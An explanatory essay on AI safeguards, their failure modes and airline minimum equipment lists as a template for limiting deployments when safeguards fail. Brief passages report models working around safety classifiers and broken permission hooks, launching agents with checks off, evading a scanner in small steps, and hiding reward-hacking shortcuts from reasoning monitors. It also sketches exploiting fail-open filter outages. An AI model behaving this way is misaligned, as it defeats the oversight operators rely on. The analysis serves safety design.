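# Limiting What a Deployed AI System May Do When Its Safeguards Fail

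## What AI safeguards do and why permission to deploy depends on them

An AI safeguard, in the narrow sense, is anything outside a model's own training that prevents, detects or stops harm from an AI system in use. (A wider sense includes training a model to refuse harmful requests.) Companies that run large AI models usually put several safeguards around each one: programs that read what users ask, programs that watch what the model does, and people who review the doubtful cases. Some models were acceptable to release only because of these safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research with advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies, records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 after tests before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological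 weapons. If a release depends on safeguards in this way, it matters a good deal what the company does when one of them fails.

### Deployment and agents

Deploying a model means putting it to use, whether inside the company that made it or for people outside. Some companies let outsiders reach a model only through an app. Others let programmers send it requests from their own software, and others publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. As Bengio and colleagues point out, nobody can recall published weights, and users can remove the safeguards from their own copies. A company that hosts the model on its own computers can change who may use it and for what from one hour to the next. The question of what should happen when a safeguard fails makes sense only for a hosted model.

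An AI agent is a model that takes actions as well as answering questions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines agents by a loop: the system plans a step, acts with the tools it has, observes the result, and repeats. Software around the model, which the study calls the harness, turns the model's text into actions such as running a command, and feeds the results back in. The harness can also contain checkpoints where the agent has to wait for approval. These checkpoints govern the agent's autonomy, meaning how far it can choose and carry out actions independently. Autonomy therefore depends partly on the harness, so a company can reduce it without changing the model.

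Agents also need more protection than chatbots do. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a model is often more likely to comply with a harmful request when it runs as an agent than when it runs as a chatbot. Evidence that a model behaves well as a chatbot is therefore not enough to show that it will behave well once it has tools.

### What each safeguard catches

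A classifier is a separate model that scores requests or outputs and triggers a block, a flag or a handover. If a customer asks a shop's assistant which cleaning products make a poisonous gas when mixed, the classifier gives the message a high score and blocks it before the assistant answers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a common arrangement with two classifiers. One checks every request and rejects the harmful ones. The other checks the request and the answer together, which catches harmful answers to requests that looked innocent.

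A safeguard can also pass a request to another model instead of blocking it. Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026, has classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy its abilities into another model. When one of them triggers, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers and the user gets a notice. This happens in under 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

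Classifiers have to work against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. For instance, a user might put a question about poisonous gas inside a request for a scene from a thriller. The worst kind is a universal jailbreak, which Clymer and colleagues define as a mechanical procedure that converts any question into one the model answers as if it had no restrictions. Developers have made models harder to jailbreak, but Bengio and colleagues found that attackers still succeeded at a high rate.

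Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and Clymer and colleagues, who use "safeguard" in the wider sense, include this training. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a review from August 2026, separates model-level measures such as training from deployment-level ones such as monitoring and access control. This distinction is useful for discussing how safeguards break down. Refusal training is part of the model, so it is present whenever the model runs, though a jailbreak may defeat it. A classifier is a separate service that can crash, or stop running after a software update, while the model keeps answering.

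A monitor is a system that watches what an agent does and raises alerts or stops it. For example, an office worker might ask an agent to clear old drafts out of a folder, and the agent might begin deleting files from the shared drive as well. A classifier that scores requests would find nothing wrong, because the harm is in the agent's actions and not in the request. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (a system card is the document in which a developer publishes its tests of a model), Anthropic reports that monitoring inside the company caught rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks, which are small programs that check whether an action is allowed. In very rare cases, the model launched further agents with permission checks off. Such events made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. The cases involving broken hooks show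 that an agent does not necessarily stop when a check on it has failed.

Some harm is visible only when many actions are viewed together. OpenAI describes a model that got around a scanner in a series of steps that could each look acceptable alone. The company paused its staff's use of the model and rebuilt its monitoring to follow whole sequences of actions.

Human review means that people check flagged requests, actions or outputs, before or after they take effect. It is for cases that call for judgment. For example, a customer writes that her father has died and asks for the balance of his account. A reviewer can't tell from the message alone whether the request is honest or fraudulent, but can telephone her and ask for documents. In the arrangement that Clymer and colleagues describe, a person looks at the most serious incidents before the company reports a user to the authorities. The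 weakness of review, which Reid and colleagues describe in terms of pace and legibility, is that the reviewer must be able to keep up with the agent and understand what it did.

### How permission to deploy comes to depend on safeguards

Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of the same new model. Fable 5 is available for general use on the condition that additional safeguards, in the form of classifiers, block tasks in high-risk areas. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners may use it.

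OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* similarly requires that a model reaching its "High" capability threshold have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risks before the company deploys it. Staff write one report on what the model can do and another on how well the safeguards work. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group reads both, judges the remaining risk, and advises the company's leaders on whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

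A safety case makes the reasoning behind such a decision explicit. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Clymer and colleagues wrote an example for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could, without safeguards, give real help to someone planning large-scale harm. The top claim is that the assistant does not raise the risk above a threshold. One supporting claim is that the risk stays below the threshold if the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures. A separate claim is that the safeguards will stay in place for as long as the deployment lasts.

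Their model of risk shows how much hangs on that condition. The harm to expect in a year is

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of misuse attempts, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t. (The developer compares R with the harm to expect if there were no AI assistant.) Safeguards enter only through p(t), by wasting the attacker's time. Someone who needs r answers, and could get Q a day from an unprotected model, would need r/Q days. If getting past the safeguards costs a further E(r) days, the same chance of success arrives only after r/Q + E(r) days.

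In an invented example, an attacker who needs 100 answers and can get ten a day needs ten days without safeguards. If evading safeguards takes another 90 days, he needs 100 days and may well give up. In the extreme case, with no safeguards at all, not even refusal training, E(r) is zero, p(t) is again the curve for the unprotected model, and R returns to the level that made safeguards necessary. When only a classifier is down, refusal training still slows the attacker somewhat, so the true risk lies between the risk with all safeguards and the risk with none. The paper describes this as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but risk clearly rises when safeguards fail, and the estimate that justified the release no longer applies to the running system.

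Clymer and colleagues base their claim that the safeguards will stay in place on the developer's own commitments and a judgment that nobody outside the company is likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards. Neither addresses the possibility that the safeguards malfunction. Their hypothetical developer prepares for attackers learning to defeat the safeguards by continuing to test after release. If the estimated risk is heading over the threshold, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access. A month may be quick enough when an attacker needs many weeks of help. Clymer and colleagues leave faster harms as an open question, and the harm an agent can do by sending money is one of these.

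Permission to deploy depends on safeguards in more ordinary settings too. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a safety case for the review of tenders, the bids that firms submit for a contract, by an AI reviewer and a human reviewer together. Their decisions were inconsistent 2.8% of the time, below the 5% limit set beforehand, and the safety case's conclusion is that the process is safe to adopt. But the 2.8% applies only to the two working together, so if the human reviewers are away for a week, there is no figure for the AI reviewing alone.

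Engineers in older industries expect a safety case to deal with this. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which compares a safety case from Google's AI laboratory with practice in aviation, rail and nuclear energy, recommends explicit "validity boundaries", the conditions under which the argument stops holding. The reviewers define these by model version, deployment setting and capability thresholds. The loss of a safeguard would be a natural addition. AI companies are some way from this standard. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes safety cases as a goal to work towards and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

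Outsiders often cannot tell which safeguards a deployment relies on. Developers disclose no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026).

### Three decisions that are easy to confuse

It is hard to decide what should happen when one of the safeguards is not running, partly because people use words like "allow" and "block" for three different decisions.

The release decision is whether to release a model to a given group of users at all. A company makes this decision at a few fixed points in a model's life. For example, OpenAI requires a model and its safeguards to pass a safety review before the model moves from research to employee use, and again before public release, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

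The request decision is whether one message gets an answer or one action goes ahead. Classifiers, monitors and reviewers make this decision constantly. When Fable 5 passes a biology question to the less capable model, that is a request decision and a sign that the classifier works.

The scope decision sets the permitted scope of the whole deployment, which is what tasks it may do today, with how much autonomy, and for which users. OpenAI made a scope decision when it paused staff use of the model that had got around the scanner. The pause covered harmless tasks as well as risky ones because the company no longer trusted the system that distinguished between them.

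When a safeguard fails, someone has to make a scope decision about what the system may still do. The release decision was made earlier, on the assumption that the safeguard worked. Decisions about individual requests are no longer reliable, because a failed classifier may let everything through and block nothing, which can look at first as if few harmful requests came in. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, also treats release and later restriction as separate matters. Among ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety, it lists missing safety evidence before release separately from missing powers to restrict or halt deployment.

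A company could let whoever is on duty decide the scope, or it could adopt a scope rule that sets in advance the permitted scope for each combination of working and failed safeguards. Airlines use a similar rule, the minimum equipment list, which specifies which equipment may be out of order on a flight, under what conditions and for how long.

### A company with one agent and three safeguards

Suppose a company offers one agent that answers customers by chat, edits the company's code when engineers ask, and can issue payments such as refunds. Companies now tend to keep such jobs apart. The firms that Reid and colleagues consulted in 2026 mostly used agents either for internal work that people or programs could check, or for narrow customer-facing tasks under strict limits. Combining the jobs in one agent makes it possible to compare what each needs from the same safeguards.

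The company has three safeguards. A misuse classifier scores every request and reply, and blocks the harmful ones. An action monitor follows what the agent does with its tools, including the commands it runs, the files it changes and the payments it orders, and can stop the agent partway. A team of reviewers handles whatever the classifier or the monitor flags. Reviewers can approve an action, refuse it, or try to undo it afterwards.

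When the company decided to release the agent, it assumed that all three safeguards were working. "Working" needs a careful definition, but even if each safeguard is simply on or off, there are eight combinations, and the company considered only one. A scope rule for this company would state, for each of the other seven, whether the agent may still answer customers, edit code and issue payments, with how much autonomy, and for whom.

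## How aviation permits flight with broken equipment

Airlines have used something like a scope rule, the minimum equipment list (MEL), for more than 70 years. *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains how US airlines write and use these lists. The circular has no legal force of its own, but it describes one acceptable way to comply with the binding federal regulations.

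### Everything installed must work

Before airlines can use a new type of aircraft, the regulator approves the design and issues a type certificate. Each aircraft must then match the certified design and be in a condition for safe operation, so everything in the design has to work. The eCFR's *Inoperative instruments and equipment*, a section of the US federal regulations, forbids takeoff with broken equipment unless the aircraft has an approved list of equipment that may be broken and the regulator has authorised the list's use. The records available to the pilot must also describe what is broken, and the flight must follow every condition on the list.

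Any item not on the list has to work. If a component breaks and nobody has considered what would happen without it, the aircraft stays on the ground until someone repairs the component. If an airline flies with a listed item broken but ignores one of the conditions, the FAA considers the aircraft unairworthy.

Some equipment, such as wings, engines and landing gear, can never go on the list. The eCFR also excludes anything that the certification rules require and that is essential for safety under all operating conditions, and anything that the rules require for a specific kind of operation. It also excludes equipment that must work under an airworthiness directive, which is an order to correct an unsafe condition, unless the directive provides otherwise.

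At the other extreme, an aircraft can fly with a broken coffee machine. The FAA lets airlines run a separate programme for items that have no effect on safe flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a similar exception, whose examples include galley equipment, film equipment and overhead reading lamps.

Pilots of many small aircraft without turbine engines may fly with broken equipment even if they have no minimum equipment list. They may do so only if no rule requires the item for that flight, someone has removed it or disabled and labeled it, and a qualified pilot or mechanic has judged that it creates no hazard. This permission is temporary too. The FAA's *Request for Legal Interpretation Concerning Aircraft Operations with Inoperative Equipment* rejects the idea that such an aircraft could fly indefinitely with broken equipment. The owner must repair, replace, remove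 or inspect the item at the next required inspection.

### Why a flight with broken equipment can be safe

US regulators adopted the minimum equipment list for airlines in 1953 and extended it to multi-engine air taxis in 1978. The FAA's *Minimum Equipment List (MEL) Requirements* (1991), which extended it to single-engine air taxis, gives two reasons why an aircraft can be safe with broken equipment. First, not every flight needs every item. An aircraft can do without de-icing equipment if it stays out of icing conditions, and without a landing light if it does not fly at night. Second, aircraft have backups for many systems, and the equipment that still works may provide an acceptable level of safety.

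A flight with a broken item can be safe because it does not need the item or because something else does the item's job. In the first case, the airline has to give up flights that would need the item, and in the second it has to make sure that the substitute works. An AI company whose action monitor is down has the same two options. It could stop its agent from issuing payments, or have reviewers approve each payment in the monitor's place.

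Legally, an approved list is a change to the aircraft's type design that needs no new certification. In 1991 the FAA clarified, at the request of airlines and manufacturers, that an aircraft flying under its list is in a temporary condition that still meets the safety requirements for certification. In effect, the regulator has approved the aircraft both with everything working and with the item broken and the conditions in force. The AI company with three safeguards had considered only the case where all three were working when it released its agent.

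Requiring all equipment to work can also discourage operators from adding useful equipment. In 1985 the FAA told the manufacturer Beech Aircraft that all installed equipment had to function unless an approved list allowed otherwise. Operators of single-engine air taxis could not have a list at the time, so any optional equipment they bought could ground the aircraft when it broke. The FAA suspected that some operators had put off buying equipment that would have made flights safer or more efficient. An AI company would have a similar reason not to add a fourth safeguard if the failure of any safeguard, however minor, meant switching off the service.

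### From the master list to the airline's own list

The manufacturer proposes a master minimum equipment list for the aircraft type, usually during its first certification. A board of technical specialists, engineers and FAA inspectors develops the list from this proposal, and a manager in the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Division approves it.

Manufacturers have recently taken on more of this work. The FAA's *N 8900.707*, a notice to its inspectors, describes a voluntary procedure in which the manufacturer manages how the master list is drafted, published and distributed. The FAA introduced it in 2024, and Aviation Week's *FAA Lauds New, OEM-Centric MMEL Process* reports that eight lists have been produced this way, with three more in preparation. The FAA says its Aircraft Evaluation Division is still responsible for evaluating manufacturers' requests and deciding whether to permit flight with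 a given item broken.

Master lists are public. The FAA's *Master Minimum Equipment List (MMEL)* (2026) for the Boeing 737 requires the manufacturer to give everyone unrestricted access to it, and any change to the text invalidates a copy. Boeing's *Dispatch Requirements* page offers such lists for download and notes that the contents belong to the FAA.

An airline then writes its own list, adapting the master list to its equipment and the flights it operates. Its list may be stricter than the master list but not looser. For instance, the airline may shorten the time allowed for a repair or add a condition. It may also leave out an item, in which case that item has to work. To add an item that the master list lacks, the airline normally has to ask the FAA to change the master list first.

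The FAA divides approval of the airline's list into five phases. The airline first consults the inspectors who oversee it. It then submits its draft, along with equipment records, training material and any manuals the draft refers to. The inspectors compare the draft with the master list, the regulations and the flight manual, normally within 90 days. They separately review the airline's programme for managing repairs. Once the airline has corrected any deficiencies, the FAA issues the authorisation.

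The repair programme gets its own review because a permission to fly with broken equipment is sound only if there are good arrangements for ending it. The airline must state who may put off a repair and plan how to bring the parts, mechanics and aircraft together. It tracks when each item broke and when it was fixed. Supervisors review how many items are awaiting repair on each aircraft and why any repair is late. If a part is unavailable, they check that the airline has a valid order for it with a firm delivery date.

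After approval, airlines should still submit matching changes to their own lists within 90 days of a mandatory revision to the master list. The deadline may be shorter if the revision removes a permission.

The FAA withdrew one such permission in 2023, for a valve on the Boeing 737 MAX that controls the heating used to keep ice off the engine inlet. The master list had let airlines fly with one of these valves locked open, which left this protective heating on even when it should have been off. The FAA then received a report that more than five minutes of heating in dry air could, in certain conditions, overheat part of the inlet until it failed. It prohibited departures under that entry, explaining that it needed further analysis to determine whether continued use would cause such a failure.

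### One entry in full

The entry for the Boeing 737's wing anti-ice valves is an example. Hot air from the engines passes through these valves to the wings and keeps ice from forming. If a valve sticks closed, the heating it controls is lost. The FAA's master list has the following entry for this fault.

| Part of the entry | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Number installed | 2 | The aircraft normally has two valves |
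| Number required | 0 | Both may be inoperative if the conditions hold |
| Proviso | Valve closed, and no flight in known or forecast icing conditions | The aircraft may fly only where it does not need the heating |
| Exception | No extended operations beyond 120 minutes | The permission does not cover certain routes far from a diversion airport |
| Procedures | (M) and (O) | Maintenance and operations staff each have steps to carry out |
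| Repair category | C | The airline has ten days to repair the valve |

The zero in the second row means that a 737 can fly without working wing heating only if the flight meets the conditions in the rows below.

Suppose a mechanic finds a valve stuck closed at 10 a.m. on January 26 and records the fault. The airline can repair the valve at once or defer the repair under the list. If it defers the repair, someone has to carry out the maintenance procedure, marked (M), before the aircraft flies. The master list leaves the steps to the airline, which writes them based on a guide published by Boeing, and the FAA reviews them. For a different valve, one of the FAA's example instructions is to deactivate the valve and lock it closed according to a specific section of the maintenance manual.

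The operations procedure, marked (O), covers planning and flying with the item broken. The crew usually carries it out, but sometimes the dispatcher, who plans the flight from the ground, does so instead. For example, if a satellite navigation unit is broken, the crew or dispatcher may have to submit a new flight plan that follows fixed airways.

The operator then attaches a placard, a label to let crews and mechanics know that the item is inoperative. EASA advises operators to put the placard beside the item's control or indicator where practical. The placard does not replace the logbook entry.

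The dispatcher and the captain share responsibility for the decision to depart. The broken valve should appear on the dispatch release, the document that specifies the conditions for the flight. The dispatcher also has to plan a route that avoids ice. Before departure, the captain must have direct access to the list. A telephone or radio call is not enough. The FAA argued in 1991 that a call would not ensure that the pilot has all the essential information. In Europe, the crew of a commercial flight must also accept the broken items before departure.

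The aircraft can leave with the broken valve if the forecast along the route is dry. If the forecast changes to icing an hour before departure, the aircraft has to wait or take another route. The repair is due by the end of February 5. After that, the aircraft may not fly, whatever the weather, until someone repairs the valve or the airline obtains an extension.

A valve can also stick open, and the master list has separate conditions for this. On 737 models from the -300 onwards, only one of the two valves may be stuck open. The conditions concern engine thrust, air conditioning, cabin pressure and hot weather, and they do not forbid flight in ice. Whoever writes an entry therefore has to consider how a part has failed as well as which part it is.

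The cockpit lights that show the positions of the wing valves also have an entry. If a light is broken, the airline has to verify that the valve works before the aircraft flies into icing conditions. For the similar lights for the engine anti-ice valves, the airline can either verify the valve before each departure or treat it as inoperative and accept the restrictions for a broken valve. An airline that cannot tell whether an engine valve works can therefore fall back on the safe assumption that it does not.

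A draft revision of the FAA's *Master Minimum Equipment List (MMEL)* for the Boeing 787 has a more complicated entry. The aircraft has two engine anti-ice systems and may fly with one broken, subject to conditions on the broken system, on other equipment, and on where the aircraft goes. Mechanics must lock the broken system's valve closed, and the crew must leave its switch off, so that the system stays in a known state. The ignition systems on the affected engine must work. The aircraft must avoid known or forecast ice and stay within 120 minutes of a suitable airport.

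Restrictions can also increase as more equipment fails. The 737 has two air conditioning packs, which also supply the air that keeps the cabin pressurised. For many versions, the FAA's list limits an aircraft with one broken pack to 25,000 feet. If both are broken, the aircraft must fly without cabin pressure and carry no ordinary cargo in its lower compartments, and on newer versions certain fans must be working. In either case, it may not fly long routes far from an airport. An AI company's scope rule could similarly withdraw more tasks as more of a safeguard stops working.

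### How long a repair can wait

Each entry has a repair category, which sets the longest time the aircraft may keep flying with the item broken (the repair interval). The US and European intervals are the same, but the rules on extensions differ.

| Category | Repair interval | Extension in the US without prior FAA approval | One-time extension in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | As stated in the entry | No | No |
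| B | 3 calendar days | Once | Once, if the authority allows it |
| C | 10 calendar days | Once | Once, if the authority allows it |
| D | 120 calendar days | No | Once, if the authority allows it |

Calendar days run from midnight to midnight, and the day of discovery does not count. An airline therefore has between three and four days to repair a category B fault, with the most time if it records the fault just after midnight.

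Category A is for items that need their own repair interval, which need not be measured in calendar days. The FAA's 787 list requires one type of engine anti-ice valve to be repaired within ten flights if mechanics have locked it in a middle position. If one of a cockpit voice recorder's two functions still works, the fault is in category C and the airline has ten days to repair it. If neither works, the fault is in category A and the airline has three "flight-days", which are days on which the aircraft begins at least one flight, and at least one function of the flight data recorder must be working.

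In the US, an airline may extend a category B or C repair interval once on its own, and it should notify the FAA within 24 hours. The extension can be no longer than the original interval, so a category C item can go unrepaired for up to 20 days. Any further extension, or any extension for category A or D, needs the FAA's agreement. If the FAA sees evident abuse, it may deny an airline the right to grant its own extensions.

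EASA makes the repair intervals mandatory for commercial flights and recommends them for non-commercial ones. Both regulators treat the interval as an outer limit and want airlines to repair items as early as they can.

### What an applicant must show

An airline or manufacturer that wants permission to fly with a broken item must justify it in a proposal, for which the FAA's circular lists sixteen points. The applicant describes the item's purpose, the effect of departing without it, any rules that require it and the extra work for the crew. The applicant must also disclose conflicts with the flight manual and explain whether the crew needs the item for an emergency procedure and how its loss affects what the aircraft can do in an emergency. The FAA may reject a proposal if this information is inadequate.

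One of the sixteen points is the "transfer of function", meaning whatever does an item's job while it is broken. The 787, for example, has three pitot probes that measure airspeed, each with a heater that keeps out ice. Under the FAA's list, the aircraft may fly with the right heater broken because the left and centre probes can still measure airspeed. Both of their heaters must work, and someone must inspect both probes before each departure. When the 737's wing anti-ice valves are broken, by contrast, no other equipment has to take over the heating, because the airline keeps the aircraft away from ice.

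The applicant must also identify the next most critical failure, which can be understood as the further fault that would do the most harm once the item is broken. With the right pitot heater out, for example, an obvious candidate is the loss of a second heater during the flight. An aircraft with a broken item takes off with less safety margin, and an item that seems dispensable while everything else works may be the only protection against the next fault.

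The AI company whose action monitor has stopped can use the same questions. It has to know who or what now checks the agent's payments, and what would happen if that substitute failed too. If the reviewers now do the checking, the company still has to show that they have enough time and information to do the monitor's work.

Two commenters on the FAA's proposal for its 1991 rule complained that pilots could not always follow their emergency checklists because equipment the checklists called for was already broken at departure. The FAA answered that it considers such equipment when it approves a master list and that airlines' lists should not include it. It invited pilots and airlines to report any lists that did.

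The conditions have to be specific. The FAA may refuse to approve an airline's list that contains a proviso like "May be inoperative provided procedures do not require its use." To apply that condition, a pilot at the gate would first have to work out which procedures it refers to. Master lists deliberately contain general phrases of this kind because they serve many airlines with different operations. The 787 list, for instance, permits flight with both ice detectors broken if "alternate procedures are established and used". Each airline has to replace that phrase with the actual procedure in its own list. EASA similarly requires operators to draw up the alternate procedures before the authority approves their lists.

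An FAA example of a good replacement concerns distance measuring equipment, a radio aid that shows the crew how far the aircraft is from a ground station. The master list permits flight without it "As required by 14 CFR", the federal aviation regulations. An acceptable airline list would instead permit flight without it below 24,000 feet, a condition the crew can check on the altimeter.

If an item may be broken under either of two sets of conditions, the FAA advises airlines to write out each set in full instead of joining them with "or". A reader can then see exactly which conditions belong together.

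Even a well-written list mainly covers broken items one at a time. EASA acknowledges that a master list is unlikely to cover every combination of broken items, so operators have to judge how the faults interact.

### The cut-off at takeoff

A minimum equipment list governs the decision to depart. It stops applying when the pilot increases power to begin the takeoff. If something breaks after that, the crew follows the flight manual and its checklists. The list applies again before the next takeoff.

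The list still applies while the aircraft taxis from the gate to the runway. If a fault appears then, the FAA does not allow the flight to continue under its original release. The captain contacts the dispatcher and the maintenance staff. If the faulty item is not on the list, the aircraft must go back for repairs. If it is on the list, they may be able to defer the repair, carry out the procedures, and add the new restrictions to the flight plan and the release. The FAA can approve procedures that let the crew do its part without returning to the gate. But if the entry calls for a mechanic's inspection, the aircraft may not take off until a mechanic has done it.

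The FAA's 1989 proposal to give crews access to the list during flight as well led to a dispute over the boundary at takeoff. The Regional Airline Association objected that it might be safer if one pilot in a two-person crew did not have to read the list in the air. The Aerospace Industries Association argued that the wording was completely unsuitable for use in flight. The FAA agreed that the list is a document for dispatch and left the proposal out of its 1991 final rule.

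The objections make sense because a crew in the air cannot stay where it is and needs instructions for flying and landing safely with what still works. The minimum equipment list can forbid a flight whenever a condition is not met because the crew can stay on the ground. The list therefore relies on a moment when not going ahead is safe and someone has the time and authority to decide.

### What counts as inoperative

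A list works only if people can agree on whether an item is broken. EASA counts an item as inoperative if it does not serve its purpose or does not work consistently within its approved limits or tolerances. The FAA's definition is almost identical. Under both, an item can be inoperative while still partly working. A valve that opens nine times out of ten is inoperative because it does not work consistently, and a gauge that always gives a reading is inoperative if the reading is outside the approved tolerance.

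EASA also cautions that a fault message does not necessarily mean an item is inoperative. Some items can tolerate internal faults, and the computers that monitor them report those faults to maintenance staff. A unit with two channels, for example, might trigger a message when it loses one and still do its whole job with the other. To decide whether an item is inoperative, the mechanic has to compare what it does with its purpose and approved limits, which is possible only because someone wrote them down beforehand.

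## When a safeguard counts as working

An AI company can judge whether a safeguard is working if it has written down what the safeguard is for and how well it must perform. The company with one agent, for example, might require its action monitor to check every command, file change and payment before it takes effect, respond within two seconds, and catch at least 95% of the harmful actions in a standard test. Without such figures, nobody can tell whether a monitor that catches 80% has failed or has always performed at that level.

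A safeguard counts as working if it runs, covers all the traffic it should, catches as much as the developer assumed when deciding to release the system, and has no known weakness that makes it much easier to defeat than the developer assumed then. It can fail any one of these conditions while meeting the other three.

| Failure | Example | How the company would notice | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
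| Outage | The classifier has crashed | Its regular "alive" signal stops | Seconds to minutes |
| Coverage gap | The monitor never sees payments that go through a new piece of software | More actions taken than actions checked | Minutes if the company compares the counts, otherwise perhaps never |
| Silent decline | The classifier misses one harmful request in ten, where it used to miss one in a hundred | It starts to miss planted test cases | Hours to weeks, depending on the number of tests |
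| Known bypass | A jailbreak is circulating online | The company's own testers or an outsider report it | Unpredictable |

The times are rough estimates for a company that runs the checks in the third column. The same conditions apply to people. For example, a review team can be present but so overloaded that it approves whatever it sees. If the company cannot tell whether a safeguard meets one of the conditions, the cautious choice is to treat it as failed, as an airline may do with an engine valve whose position light is broken.

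### Outages, and what happens to the traffic

When a safeguard stops running, it can fail open, letting traffic pass unchecked, or fail closed, blocking all traffic until it is running again. Designers of electric door locks face the same choice. In a power cut, a fire exit should unlock, while a vault should stay locked.

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets other companies build products on OpenAI's models, has a filter that fails open. Several classifiers score each request and answer for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and customers can add others, such as one for jailbreaks. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, as of April 2026, if the filter is down or cannot finish in time, "your request still completes without content filtering".

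When the filter has not run, the customer's program still receives the complete answer, with status code 200, which signals success. The only sign of trouble is an error message in a part of the response named content_filter_results. A request that the filter rejects returns code 400, which signals an error, so an engineer who watches only the number of failed requests would see it fall during an outage, when the filter rejects nothing.

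Microsoft advises customers to look for the error message. A customer's program can then withhold the unfiltered answer, which makes the filter fail closed for that product. This precaution fails if the program looks for the error under the wrong field name, because it will find no error and pass on every unfiltered answer. A November 2025 version of Microsoft's documentation gave the field name in the singular, as content_filter_result.

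The program also has to check early enough. If a customer has chosen to stream answers, the service sends each segment to the user as soon as it is ready, so a program that checks only at the end is too late. The delay can do more harm with an agent. If the agent issues a refund based on an unfiltered answer, the money may be gone before anyone learns that the filter was off.

The obvious argument for failing open is that it keeps products running. If the filter failed closed, one fault could stop service for every customer at once, including those who rarely receive a harmful request. The risk of failing open depends on who is sending the requests. Suppose a filter misses 1% of harmful requests when it runs, and is down 1% of the time. If harmful requests arrive at random, about 2% of them get through. But someone who notices the outage can send all their harmful requests during it, and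 all of them will get through.

An attacker might be able to cause a filter to fail instead of waiting for it to happen. If a filter lets requests pass when it runs out of time, anyone who found a type of request that slows it down could get their own requests past it whenever they liked. A filter that fails closed would block those requests. This attack is hypothetical, but a company that chooses to fail open should test for it.

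Outages can also come and go. On October 27, 2026, the detection of unsafe topics failed intermittently in AI Security for Apps, a product that customers of the internet company Cloudflare use to protect their AI applications. According to Cloudflare's status page *Issues with AI Security for Apps* (2026), the company began investigating at 16:31 UTC and was working on a fix three minutes later. In those first updates, Cloudflare did not say whether requests passed unchecked while detection was failing, which is what a customer would most need to know.

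A safeguard with an intermittent fault can pass a quick test if it happens to be working at the time. EASA's definition covers this by counting an item as inoperative if it does not work consistently. A scope rule could likewise count a classifier as failed until it has run without a fault for a fixed time.

### Traffic that never reaches the safeguard

A safeguard can work correctly and still cover only part of a system's traffic. Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI products, lets customers apply sets of controls, called guardrails, to models and agents. According to Microsoft, as of June 2026 these guardrails did not check the input or output of audio models such as Whisper, and they did not apply to agents that customers had developed outside Microsoft's own agent service, even if those agents were registered on the platform. Some controls worked on models but not yet on agents,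 and adding one of these to an agent's guardrail had no effect.

An agent's guardrail also completely replaces the underlying model's guardrail, so strict settings on the model do not protect an agent with loose ones. In one of Microsoft's examples, an agent's guardrail scans requests and final answers for violence, but the customer has not set it up for tool calls, the instructions an agent sends to other software. As a result, it scans neither the calls nor the data they return. The company with one agent would issue its refunds through such calls.

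A filter that blocks harmful requests typed straight into the model may still miss requests that arrive through an agent, because those may take a different path. An engineer who tests only the direct route would not find this gap and could conclude that the filter works.

A dispute about election answers in the autumn of 2026 raised the same issue. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of how seven AI products answered voters' questions before the US midterm elections. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) report in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the study covered 151,872 answers. On questions about voting, Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which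 summarises a report by the broadcaster NPR, includes Anthropic's reply. A spokesman said that because the researchers had done part of the work through an API, the interface that lets programs send requests to a model, some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active.

IFPG answered that it had compared Claude's API and web responses and found them similar. If so, any missing safeguards made little difference to these answers, though the exchange does not establish whether any were missing. Anthropic's reply implies that the same model can have different safeguards depending on how a request reaches it, and that researchers who tested it at length could not be sure which ones were on.

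Coverage matters inside AI companies too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers need the same access as employees, partly because many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. Apollo, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, gives the example of whether a company's monitors cover all its deployments. A tester who receives only the finished model cannot find this out.

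### Safeguards that catch less than they did

A safeguard can also become less effective, even if nobody changes it, when the model it monitors changes. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A monitor can check this text for signs of trouble, but this helps only as long as the model writes down what it is doing.

A developer may penalise its model during training for taking shortcuts, which are ways to score well on a task without doing it as intended. If the penalty accidentally applies to the model's written reasoning too, the model may learn to take shortcuts without mentioning them.

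If a model stops mentioning some of the shortcuts it takes, counting shortcuts in its written reasoning will overstate any improvement. A company therefore can't use the number of alerts to tell whether a monitor works, because fewer alerts may mean less harm or a worse monitor.

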